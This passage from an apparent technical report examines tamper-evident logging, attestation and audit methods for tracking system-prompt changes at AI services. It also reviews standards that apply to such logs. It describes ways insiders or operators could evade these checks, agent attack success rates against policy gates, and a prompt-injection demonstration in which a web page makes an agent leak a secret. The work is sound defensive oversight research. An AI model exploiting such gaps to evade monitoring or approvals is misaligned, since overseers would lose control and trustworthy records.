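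The logs don't show whether an entry is legitimate. Laurie and colleagues leave that check to monitors, programs that download every new entry and look for specified names. A prompt log also needs readers, and a company could copy this arrangement by regularly sending each employee a list of the approvals recorded under their name. Employees could then notice if a colleague had used their account to approve something.

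RFC 9162 officially replaced RFC 6962, but practice has not followed it. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, would close its RFC 6962 logs on 28 February 2026 in favour of a design called the Static CT API. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that the new logs need fewer computing resources and are easier to download. Some other authorities still use the older type. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 discussion of which logs the authorities use, finds that most authorities rely mainly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

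Ease of downloading matters for security because nobody can check a log they can't read. In June 2026, someone trying to copy some old DigiCert logs complained that they were too slow to download before their announced closure. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*, agreed to keep some of them open longer and raised the limit to five requests a second for each server. A company that wanted to obstruct an auditor of its prompt log could set a low request limit without altering any entries.

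Certificate logs can close because certificates expire, but an old prompt may matter in a lawsuit years later. When a log closes, its operator should publish a final head so that nobody can add entries afterwards. The operator should do the same when the log's hash function grows weak, because a log can't change its hash function partway through. A company could close its prompt log every year, enter the final head as the first entry of the next log, and keep both logs.

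### Two versions of the same log

Operators sign their log heads, which contain the number of entries, the time and the top hash. The signature stops an operator from later denying that it issued the head.

A tamper-evident log doesn't stop the operator from showing different versions of the log to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the company's engineers see a log that contains the third edit, while the outside auditor sees one without it. The operator adds new entries to both and signs both heads. Each log passes every inclusion and consistency check, so neither the engineers nor the auditor, working alone, will find anything wrong.

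The two groups can expose it by comparing heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different hashes prove that the operator cheated, since nobody else could have signed them. If the entry counts differ, the groups can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce. RFC 9162 leaves the exchange of heads between readers to future research and advises treating each log as a trusted third party until then, which is a considerable limitation when the log is meant to expose cheating by its own operator.

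A witness is an independent party that routinely compares the log's heads. It stores the latest head it has accepted and, when the operator issues a new one, demands a consistency proof between the two. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new head and stores it in place of the old one. Readers refuse any head that too few witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses have to be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To show two conflicting heads to different readers, the operator needs k signatures on each, so the number of witnesses who signed both is at least

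2k − n

An honest witness never signs two conflicting log heads. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses to get both heads accepted. If readers require three signatures, one corrupt witness may be enough. If they require only two, the operator can show one head to two honest witnesses and the other head to two different ones, without corrupting anyone.

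Haber and Stornetta proposed another defence in 1991. The document's hash selects who must sign, so a cheat can't pick accomplices. If half of all participants would join in a fraud and a certificate needs 40 signatures, the cheat would have to try about 2⁴⁰ documents, or about a trillion, to find one that selected only accomplices. This scheme suits a large public network better than a company with five possible witnesses.

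A company's auditor, a major customer and a university could all act as witnesses for a prompt log. They would receive only hashes, so the prompts could stay secret. The company should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "temperature 0.7" and confirm the guess by hashing it. Competitors could also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that write one another's latest hash into their own logs, so that nobody could rewrite one log unnoticed without also rewriting the others.

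### Write-once storage and separate servers

Log heads reveal a deletion but can't restore the deleted entry. To restore it, the company needs a copy that the insider can't reach. Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography can't prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware that can't overwrite what it has stored, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud providers offer a software equivalent, storage that blocks the deletion of a file before a set date.

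The other common option is to send each entry immediately to a log server that different people administer. Schneier and Kelsey consider this simpler wherever the connection is fast and always available, as it usually is inside a company. An insider who edits prompts would then need help from someone who runs the log server to alter those entries.

| | Write-once storage | Separate log server | Witnessed log heads |
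|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an old entry | Impossible while the medium works as intended | Possible for the server's administrators | Possible, but detectable |
| Recovering the text | Yes | Yes, if the server is intact | No |
| Who could defeat it | Someone who destroys or replaces the medium | The server's administrators, or someone who cuts the connection | The operator together with enough witnesses |
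| What an outsider must trust | The device and the people who keep it | The company's division of duties | A sufficient number of witnesses |

Write-once storage gives outsiders less assurance than its name suggests. In slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach object that such devices are secure only if they work correctly, which a customer or regulator can't check remotely. An administrator could also write a cleaned-up log to a new disk and present it as the original. A separate log server is vulnerable when the connection fails, because entries then wait on the machine that the insider controls.

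The methods work well together. Once a branch of Crosby and Wallach's tree is full, its hash never changes, so a program can write the log to write-once storage in order as it grows. For prompt changes, a reasonable arrangement is a separate server with write-once copies and witnessed heads. The server and the copies preserve the text, and the heads let outsiders check that they have received the original log.

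### What the proofs establish

Crosby and Wallach state the guarantee for an older and a newer log head with a valid consistency proof between them. If one inclusion proof shows that entry x is at position i under the older head, and another shows that entry y is at position i under the newer head, then x and y are the same. This means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered anything that the older head covered.

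This holds only under certain assumptions:

- Nobody can find collisions in the hash function.
- Nobody has forged or stolen the signatures that readers rely on.
- Someone outside the insider's control received a head that covered the entry before the insider changed it, and still has that head.
- That person's head reaches the people who are checking the log, or enough honest witnesses have compared heads for them.
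- Somebody actually runs the checks.

Companies are most likely to neglect the last three, which are matters of organisation. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, name the "reliable availability of certain hash values" as one of the two things their method depends on. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who knows nobody will audit a particular head is free to change the entries that only that head protects. They suggest that auditors could save effort by checking heads at random, which would eventually catch an operator who tampers regularly. Random checking is a poor defence against an insider who deletes one entry. If the auditor keeps a random one in ten of the hourly heads, and the insider deletes an entry after only one head has covered it, the deletion will go undetected nine times out of ten. If 24 heads cover the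 entry before it is deleted, that chance falls to 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Since an auditor needs to keep only the latest head it has checked, checking every head is better for a prompt log.

A failed proof shows that the log differs from what the operator once signed, but not who changed it or why. A disk fault, or an engineer restoring a backup that lacks the last hour of entries, would make the log fail the same checks as a deliberate deletion.

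A valid proof shows only that an entry has been in the log since a certain head, not that the entry is true. The name and time on it may be false, as they may be on a Git commit. Witnesses can narrow down when it was added. If the noon head covered 500 entries and the one o'clock head covered 520, entry 510 was added between noon and one, whatever date it bears. This exposes backdated approvals, such as one that somebody adds a week after the edit it approves.

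Insiders who control the machine can write convincing false entries from the start. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker whose break-in was never logged might log a fake one hours later, misleading investigators about when the real one happened.

A log best covers prompt edits that nobody has a reason to falsify until long after they are made. Haber and Stornetta call documents of this kind "tamper-unpredictable". A company's routine papers are an example. A few later turn out to be incriminating, but by then they have been time-stamped and it is too late to change them. The instruction that made Claude Code worse at programming in April 2026 was a change of this sort, because the people who approved it had no idea that anyone would investigate it. But an insider who secretly slants a prompt knows from the start which entry will be incriminating, and so has every reason to write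 a misleading entry or leave the edit out of the log.

### Making the log a condition of release

A log can't reveal an edit that nobody logged, and the proofs above would still be valid. Haber and Stornetta suggested a way to reduce this problem in their first paper, using the example of a telephone exchange. If the exchange needs linking information from the previous call to connect the next one, nobody can make a call that is left out of the chain.

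Certificate Transparency applies the same idea through browsers. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed delay. Browsers can then refuse certificates that come without these timestamps. For its certificates to work in browsers that do this, a certificate authority has to log them, and an attacker can't use an unlogged certificate against those browsers.

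Servers that already refuse unsigned settings need only a small addition to do the equivalent for prompts. Before release, the release service enters the bundle's hash, author and approvals in the log. It sends the bundle to the servers with an inclusion proof and a witnessed log head, and each server checks the proof along with the signature. An insider can then put an unapproved prompt into use only by leaving an entry in the log or finding a way around the check.

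Servers should require a full inclusion proof rather than accept a promise to log the bundle later. A prompt release can easily wait a few seconds for the proof. When a promise is enough, according to Laurie and colleagues, a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone can find it in the log, because the operator may also hand out a head as old as the delay allows. A 24-hour limit therefore allows up to 48 hours. The Grok edit of May 2025 lasted less than a day, so under that limit it could have ended before it appeared in the log.

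Investigators must also be able to use the log entry to retrieve the text. A hash in the log proves that some bundle existed, but if the insider deletes the only copy, investigators can't tell what it contained. The log server should therefore store the whole bundle before it issues the proof.

Write paths that bypass a signature check, such as altered server software and upstream code, also bypass this check, and an insider can still log a harmful edit under an innocent description. But under the rule, editing one database row is no longer enough, so the insider has to tamper with server software or leave a permanent copy of the edit.

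The rule also makes the log a point of failure, since no new prompt can go live while the log is down. Certificate authorities reduce a similar risk by using several logs, which also makes it harder for an authority and a log operator to conspire. A company could do the same. If the logs were unavailable, it could still let its servers return to any bundle they had already checked, and record the rollback afterwards. That would cover most emergencies, because the text of the older bundle is already in the log.

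## Audit systems built for language-model services

Researchers have built several such logs for language-model services but have seldom measured how well the logs work. The broadest design for recording changes is the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 with an open-source Python library.

### An audit trail in three layers

The first layer captures events through emitters, small pieces of code that attach to software a company already runs. One emitter records the stages of a training run. Another records how long each request to the live model took, along with hashes of the request and the answer. Engineers can also call a general logger from any script, for example when a prompt or sampling setting changes. Managers and risk staff use a command-line tool to record approvals, formal statements about matters such as licences, and waivers (permissions to skip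 a normal control for a limited time or purpose).

The second layer stores the events in a text file, one per line, and links them in a hash chain. The third layer is for auditors. Its verifier recalculates the chain and gives the position of the first entry that doesn't match. Its filters select the events for one model or deployment, such as every change to a bank's chatbot in the week before a complaint. An industry could also set its own rules, such as requiring an approval event before every deployment.

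Companies can link their logs without sharing them. A model's supplier can publish a signed reference to one of its log entries, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version. This would help when the supplier controls the safety classifier and a customer controls the system prompt.

Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but publish no timings or storage figures. They work through two invented cases, the bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. No auditor tried the tools, and the researchers leave the question of how auditors would use such a log to future research. The library is good evidence that a basic log takes little code to add, but it doesn't show that the log would help in a real investigation.

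The prototype is also weak against insiders. It uses no secret key for its chain and doesn't send the log head elsewhere, so anyone who can write to the file could rewrite the chain unnoticed. The paper recommends signatures and external time-stamping for stronger deployments.

### A sample record of a prompt edit

The train assistant's log might record one edit as follows. The field names loosely follow the paper's format, the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

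```
{
  "event_id":      "cfg-000412",
  "timestamp":     "2026-11-12T14:05:09Z",
  "event_type":    "ServingConfigChanged",
  "deployment_id": "train-assistant",
  "author":        "a.moreau",
  "approver":      "k.lindqvist",
  "approved_at":   "2026-11-12T13:48:30Z",
  "reason":        "Answers left out the refund fee on night trains",
  "old_bundle":    "7c1e...a904",
  "new_bundle":    "e35b...1d72",
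  "tests":         { "tasks": 860, "old_passed": 602,
                     "new_passed": 607, "results": "90af...c3e8" },
  "rollout_share": 0.05,
  "expires":       "2026-11-19T14:00:00Z",
  "prev_hash":     "51d0...7be6",
  "curr_hash":     "b82c...40f1"
}
```

A program can check much of this record without interpreting the prompt. It can confirm that the author and approver are different people, that the approval came before the release, and that the stored test results still match their hash. It can also search earlier entries for the hash of the bundle being replaced. If no earlier entry records that bundle's release, someone probably made an unlogged edit between the logged releases. This check works only if the release software gets the hash from the running servers instead of copying it from the previous entry.

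The rollout share is 5%, so most users still get the old bundle. Nobody can edit the first entry, so if the trial goes well, the company adds a second one that raises the share. If nobody extends the trial by 19 November, the servers go back to the old bundle.

Software can check the reason field less than any other. An insider can write a plausible reason, but an investigator can compare it with the text of both bundles and ask the approver whether it seemed true at the time.

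### Tracing an answer back to its settings

Suppose a customer complains in January about an answer from 14 November. The date doesn't identify the settings, because two bundles were live that day. The company can solve this by having the server stamp each response with the hash of the bundle that produced it. The investigator then does the following:

1. Find the stamp on the customer's answer, in this case e35b...1d72.
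2. Search the log for the entry that released this bundle, which is cfg-000412.
3. Retrieve the bundle from storage and recalculate its hash, to confirm that it is the same file.
4. Read the prompt, classifier thresholds and sampling settings in the bundle, and the names of the author and approver in the log.
5. Run the customer's question under both the old and new bundles several times, to see whether the edit explains the answer.

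The stamps take little space. One 32-byte stamp per conversation, at 100,000 conversations an hour, would take up about 28 GB a year. If the prompt changes partway through a conversation, each response needs its own stamp.

The server should also sign the stamp together with a hash of the question and answer. Otherwise a customer could attach a real stamp to an invented answer, or the company could deny having sent a real answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements of this kind for model services, which would also reveal whether a middleman had rewritten a request. It warns that these statements do not rule out hidden prompts or prove which weights produced the answer. An insider who controls the server software could also make it stamp every answer with the approved bundle's hash while using another prompt.

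### Separation of duties for AI agents

AI agents increasingly make changes themselves, so a company may want to apply separation of duties to them too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests this on agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer. The study does not cover prompt edits, but its gate faces many of the attacks that a gate for prompt edits would face.

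The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. Jing tested versions of the system on 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a dangerous command and 54 harmless tasks.

| Controls in place | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
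|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check of the file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which limits where a program can write, caused the final drop in successful attacks and all of the incorrect refusals. Much of the protection therefore came from the operating system rather than from dividing the work among four roles.

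The result on approvals is the most useful one for prompt changes. An early version of the gate approved a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. Once the executor compared the file's hash with the approved hash just before running the file, the system blocked 28 of 31 attempts to misuse an approval, up from 19. Another early version let agents use an approval twice, until Jing made each approval valid only once. These are good reasons to tie a prompt's approval to its exact hash and to let each approval authorise only one release.

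Jing also gave three commercial models a system prompt that required approval before any dangerous action, and they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. However, the study's main results count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. The models may therefore have followed the instruction more often than this figure suggests. The study counts the gate's requests the same way, so the gate's results may also look worse than they would if an attentive person answered them.

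The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the attacks the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. The experiments used only one computer. They also did not test agents that approve each other's requests, which is a likely problem if a company lets agents both write and review its prompts.

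### Entries that vanish from the log

The log was complete when the system handled one action at a time, but records disappeared without any error message when several programs wrote to it at once. Jing measured losses of 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn, meaning that only part of a record survived or two records had run together. The software skipped unreadable lines, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check.

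Each action should leave four records: the decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry. At the highest loss rate, 68.68% of records survive, so if losses were independent, only about 22% of actions would keep all four (0.6868⁴). An investigator could easily mistake a missing approval record for an unapproved action.

A hash chain may not reveal these losses. If a record is lost before the next program reads the end of the file, that program links its entry to the last surviving record, and the chain appears intact. If two programs link their entries to the same predecessor, the verifier reports a break that looks like tampering. Ojewale and colleagues, whose prototype also writes to a single file, leave coordinating multiple writers to future work.

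Jing's remedy lets only one program write at a time and waits until each record is on disk. This eliminated the losses in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long, which may be too slow for a log of every response. Requiring an inclusion proof before release would further protect prompt edits, because servers would refuse a bundle whose log entry had been lost.

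Logs also get slower to search as they grow. In a log of 50,000 entries, finding the newest approval took 164 ms and the oldest 676 ms. After Jing made the software search from the end, these times fell to 0.83 ms and 228 ms. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes PRISM, a security layer for agents that protects its log with a chain, secret-key codes and periodic anchors for later checks. Verifying 200 entries took at most 4.7 ms in 95% of trials, or 8.8 ms with the anchors. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, verifying a million would take less than a minute. When log delivery fails, PRISM keeps controlling the agent and the service continues, but some actions may go unrecorded. This is reasonable for a busy agent, but a poor choice for prompt edits because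 they are much rarer and can wait until logging recovers.

### Checking the machine as well as the log

A perfect log can still list one prompt while the servers use another. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software and settings a machine has loaded, can narrow this gap. It relies on a processor that isolates a program's memory, so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or change it. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain the method, which in outline works like this:

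1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software and settings it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. A customer's program asks for evidence, and the hardware signs the measurement with a key rooted in the chip.
3. The program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, which shows that it came from real hardware.
4. It compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
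5. If they match, it sends the request through an encrypted channel that ends inside the machine it has just checked.

Apple used this approach in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that answer requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurement of every software release in an append-only log. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear there. If someone at Apple ran altered software without publishing its measurement, phones would not send requests to those servers.

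The log doesn't prevent Apple from openly releasing harmful software. Outsiders may also have to wait to inspect a release, because Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of its log entry, or when the relevant update became available if that was sooner. Apple also left out the remote access that administrators normally use during an outage, which removes a write path that most services keep. But the phone sends the prompt, the choice of model and the inference parameters with each request, so the measurement of the server software does not cover them.

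Later systems include more of the serving configuration. Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure has a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes one signed statement that combines hashes of the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and the rules that filter or steer answers. It also proposes recording every change to those rules in a tamper-evident log, but the design has no working system.

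Attesting both the model server and the log server does not prevent a split view, in which the operator runs two genuine copies of the log software, has the model server write to one, and shows the auditor the other. Both copies would pass every check. Shiina and colleagues prevent this in CORDE, a prototype that records each time user data leaves the protected machine. The log creates a secret key inside its own protected hardware, and the matching public key becomes its identity. The model server is tied to that identity and sends it to users, who can check that the records they read come from the same log. A log of prompt edits could use the same method.

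CORDE's records added 0.44% to the time per task on a benchmark of agents that often call outside services. The baseline was the same work without the records, so this figure excludes the overhead of the protected hardware. Guo and colleagues, whose auditing method avoids such hardware in graphics chips, cite an overhead of about 20% for it on Nvidia's H100.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker's keys and designs, and someone has to inspect the software behind each measurement. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source code of the program that launches workloads in Google's Confidential Space and tested its attestation. The review covered version 0.3.2, so later versions need separate reviews.

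### Prompts loaded after start-up

A measurement taken at start-up covers only what the machine has loaded by then. If the measured software fetches the system prompt from a database, the measurement covers the instruction to fetch it but not the text in the database. An insider could change that text, as someone did with Grok's prompt, and the server would still produce valid attestations.

Even a setting in a configuration file may be missing from the measurement. Anjuna's *Confidential Container configuration*, documentation for a commercial product, describes a policy server address that engineers can set when they build the software or when they start it. The start-up value takes precedence. The product leaves the address out of the measured identity, so two machines with different policy servers can have the same identity. This may be useful in practice, such as for reusing one build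 in several places, but an auditor needs a list of everything the measurement leaves out.

One solution is to put the prompt inside the measured software. This is simple, but each edit then requires a new measurement and a restart. Alternatively, the measured software can contain the release service's public key and reject any prompt without a valid signature. Attestation then shows that the server accepts only signed prompts, but not which prompt it is using.

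To identify the prompt as well, the hardware can update its measurement whenever the server loads a new bundle:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(bundle))

An auditor starts with the measurement of the software, adds the bundles from the log in order, and compares the result with the measurement the hardware signed. If someone loaded an unlogged prompt at any point since the machine started, the two will differ, even if someone has since restored the approved prompt. This check works only if the measured software has no other way to change the prompt, so the auditor also has to inspect the code that assembles the prompt.

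### Proving how an answer was produced

Some researchers try to check the model's answers directly, so that customers don't have to trust special graphics chips. Their main tool is verifiable computation, which lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. Proving the computation behind every answer is far too slow, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for only a random sample.

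The provider first publishes a hash of its model. With each answer, it returns a hash that commits it to the scores the model gave possible tokens. An auditor sends questions that look like ordinary traffic, waits for the answers, and only then asks for proof. The provider reruns the request at full precision, using the same tokens, and proves how far the original scores were from the exact ones. Normal rounding causes small differences, while substituting a cheaper model causes much larger ones.

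If a provider cheats on a share α of requests, and an audit catches a bad answer with probability d, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of escape down to η is

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

If a service cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of catching each bad answer, auditing about 3,000 requests leaves the service a 5% chance of escaping detection. In tests on four open-weight models, keeping records for these audits reduced throughput by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, which is practical for a few thousand requests among billions. Guo and colleagues describe the method as not needing trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the proof step in a protected area of an Intel processor.

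*IMMACULATE* audits the choice of model, its numerical precision and the number of tokens billed. It suits cases where a provider cheats to save money, and it explicitly excludes deviations that make the service more expensive to run. It is less suited to catching an employee who slants a prompt, because doing so saves no money. The proof's inputs include the customer's question but no hidden system prompt, so a company would have to add the system prompt and the bundle's hash before the method could check the prompt.

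Random audits are also inefficient at detecting narrow edits. If a secret instruction affects one request in 10,000 and the other figures stay the same, N rises to about three million.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a newer system in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts, templates and sampling rule. Every proof checks the prompt against this commitment without revealing the text, so a swapped prompt fails the check even if it affects only one answer. To change the prompt legitimately, the provider must publish a new commitment, which shows customers when the prompt changed but not what changed in it.

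The design is far from practical for large services. Proving one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, although checking a proof of that size takes about 10 ms. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation or the generated tokens, and stricter limits need more samples and more computation. The first version does not cover separate safety classifiers or sampling settings that the customer chooses.

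| Method | Hidden system prompt | Reported cost | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Covered if the hardware measures it | About 20% on one Nvidia chip | The chip maker and the software's reviewers |
| *IMMACULATE* | Not covered | At most 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Covered, but kept secret | 450 seconds for one answer from a tiny model | The proof method and its assumptions |

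### Privacy and how long to keep records

Conversation logs can contain medical histories, trade secrets and passwords, whereas logs of configuration changes contain little personal information beyond employees' names. Researchers disagree about how much conversation data to keep. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of full text where possible, and logging who reads the log. They also warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers or users. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that systems should monitor raw prompts, retrieved documents and tool output, because attackers can hide instructions in any of them.

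Both positions make sense for their purposes. An investigator can find out who changed a prompt from the bundles and approvals, without any conversations, but needs at least some of the model's answers to find out whether the change harmed anyone. Privacy rules limited that kind of access when Anthropic investigated its server faults in 2025.

Companies differ in how much customer data they keep. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI promises some customers that it will keep no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. To detect them, the company's Private Safety Processing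 system stores encrypted content under the customer's control and reviews it automatically. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. This protects the customer's data, but it leaves OpenAI with less evidence if one of its own prompt edits causes harm.

Even 30 days may be too short, since a complaint about bad advice can arrive months later. A company can reduce the conflict by deleting conversations after a few weeks, subject to any legal minimum, but keeping the bundles, approvals and response stamps for years. If the signed stamp includes a hash of the conversation, a customer who kept a copy can later prove that it is genuine, and the company need not store the text. As with entries in a witnessed log, the company should add a random value before hashing.

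The same method lets a company delete personal information without breaking an append-only log. The company stores the sensitive text separately and puts only its hash in the log. If someone has a right to have the text deleted, the company erases it along with the random value, and every other entry still passes its checks. An insider could misuse this to destroy evidence, so each deletion needs a second person's approval and its own log entry.

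An investigation can also happen inside the protected machine. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a web page tricked an agent into sending out a user's secret. A second agent then read the saved conversation, identified the malicious page, and sent the provider a report that omitted the secret. The system recorded the report before releasing it, so the user could check what the provider had learned. The second agent's settings would need the same protection as an AI reviewer's settings.

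## What standards, laws and company commitments require

Most of these systems are prototypes, and no rule requires a company to run similar ones. Governments and standards bodies have long written rules about software changes, and since at least 2023 a few of their documents on AI have explicitly mentioned prompts. Such rules show fairly well what these bodies expect, but they are weak evidence of what companies do.

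### Duties and advice in the European standard

ETSI adopted its security standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. It is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and much of the wording is identical. In both, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The British code is voluntary, but an organisation that skips a "shall" can't honestly claim to follow it. The same applies to the European standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard, but their endorsement did not make it law.

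These are the provisions that matter most for changes to a live model:

| Provision | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Shall | An audit trail that includes the lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts |
| 5.2.1-2 | Shall | Tools to track, authenticate, secure and manage versions of AI assets |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Shall | A risk assessment when someone introduces or updates a setting |
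| 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall | Published hashes for model components that others receive |
| 5.2.4-3 | Should | An audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Should | The ability to restore a known good state |

The provision that most directly describes a prompt change log is therefore only a recommendation. A strict assessor might argue that the audit-trail requirement makes the log compulsory anyway, since nobody can document a prompt's lifecycle without recording how it changed. A company could reply that ETSI would not have added a separate recommendation if the requirement already covered change logs. The assessor would have a weaker case for a temperature setting or a classifier's threshold, because the requirement names prompts but not other settings.

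It is unclear how assessors will settle such questions. In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a site that carries UK government announcements, reported that ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity was still in development and that the UK would soon update its own code to match the European standard.

None of these provisions requires a tamper-evident log or a second person's approval. A developer could record prompt changes in a spreadsheet that the prompt's author can edit and still follow the recommendation. The same person could write a change, assess its risks and release it. The rule on hashes is stricter, but it applies to components that a developer hands over, such as downloadable weights. Customers of a hosted chatbot never receive its system prompt, so they can't check it against a hash.

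Users have no right to see the log either. Developers "can" share it with operators and users under the ETSI standard, and "may" under the British code. The ETSI standard requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but not before changing a prompt.

The duties apply to more than AI laboratories, because ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer. A bank that buys access to a model and writes its own instructions for it would probably count as one.

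### The British guide's examples

The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the consulting firm Kainos, to explain how organisations might follow its code. The resulting *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for four imaginary cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a large model provider, and a small organisation that releases its model openly.

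The guide suggests that the change log record the date, the user's ID and a description of each change. It also recommends that the chatbot's owner set up alerts for administrators when someone modifies an important prompt template that implements guardrails. The alerts would help against an insider, unless the insider is the administrator who receives them. The suggested log entry has no field for an approver, so an investigator could see who made an edit but not whether anyone had approved it.

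The example for the large model provider is less specific about prompts, even though one edit to that provider's prompts could affect millions of people. It refers back to the fraud detector example, in which the model's owner logs changes to its parameters and weights and receives an alert if anyone changes them outside the normal release pipeline. For prompts, that alert would be more useful than the log entry because it is designed to catch changes that bypass the review process, as happened at xAI in May 2025.

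Other parts of the guide go well beyond the code's wording. Sotiropoulos suggests write-once storage for the logs of critical systems with compliance requirements. In the chatbot example, the owner would give only certain staff access to the system prompt, require a second login step, and accept updates only through an automated pipeline. Backups would include the system prompt and other configuration. An organisation that did all this would have closed several of the write paths through which an employee acting alone could change a prompt. But these are examples, and the guide allows organisations to meet the code in other ways.

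The guide is less helpful on when to reassess risk. Its examples of a changed setting include a new user feedback option and a different fraud detection threshold, but not a change to a prompt's wording. Someone who rewrites a sentence in a prompt would have to decide whether that counts as updating a setting.

### What NIST's controls require at each level

The US standards agency NIST publishes a much older and more detailed catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it to their systems, and many companies use it by choice. NIST sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a failure would cause. Many controls have optional enhancements, some of which aren't in any baseline.

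The main control on changes is CM-3. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces the text, an organisation must first decide which types of change the control covers. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it after considering security and privacy, document the decision and keep a record of the change. A company could therefore exclude prompts, let any engineer edit them, and still formally comply with CM-3.

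| Measure | Control | Where NIST includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Review and approve changes | CM-3 | Moderate and high |
| Test changes before completing them | CM-3(2) | Moderate and high |
| Block changes automatically until approval arrives | CM-3(1) | High |
| Use tools that detect unauthorised changes | SI-7 | Moderate and high |
| Review past changes for unauthorised ones | CM-3(7) | No baseline |
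| Require two people to carry out a change | CM-5(4) | No baseline |
| Separate people's duties | AC-5 | Moderate and high |
| Protect audit records from alteration and deletion | AU-9 | All |
| Protect audit records with cryptography | AU-9(3) | High |

Both the moderate and high baselines require an organisation to approve changes, but only the high baseline requires software that stops unapproved ones. Under SI-7, both also require tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, but the organisation chooses what the tools check and could leave out its prompts. Periodic reviews of past changes, under CM-3(7), are optional even at the high level.

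Dual authorisation is the strongest of these controls against a lone insider. Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change* lists it as an enhancement that no baseline includes. According to STIG Viewer, which carries an older version of NIST's explanation, two people must implement the change, and both must be skilled enough to judge whether it matches what was approved. This is stricter than ordinary code review, in which a colleague approves the text and the author may then release it alone. An organisation chooses which parts of its system the rule covers, so it could require dual authorisation for changes that loosen a safety classifier and leave routine wording changes to ordinary review.

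AC-5, on separation of duties, also leaves it to the organisation to identify which duties need separating. One example in NIST's guidance is that the people who administer access rights should not also administer the audit functions. An administrator who did both could give a colleague permission to edit the live prompt, withdraw it later, and delete the log entries for both changes.

AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. At the moderate baseline, they can do this by limiting who manages the logging system. The high baseline is the most demanding of these rules on tampering because it adds cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system. Signed hashes would meet the cryptographic requirement, but NIST does not require anyone outside the organisation to hold a copy of them. A company that controlled both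 the log and the signing keys could therefore meet the high baseline and still alter its past records.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

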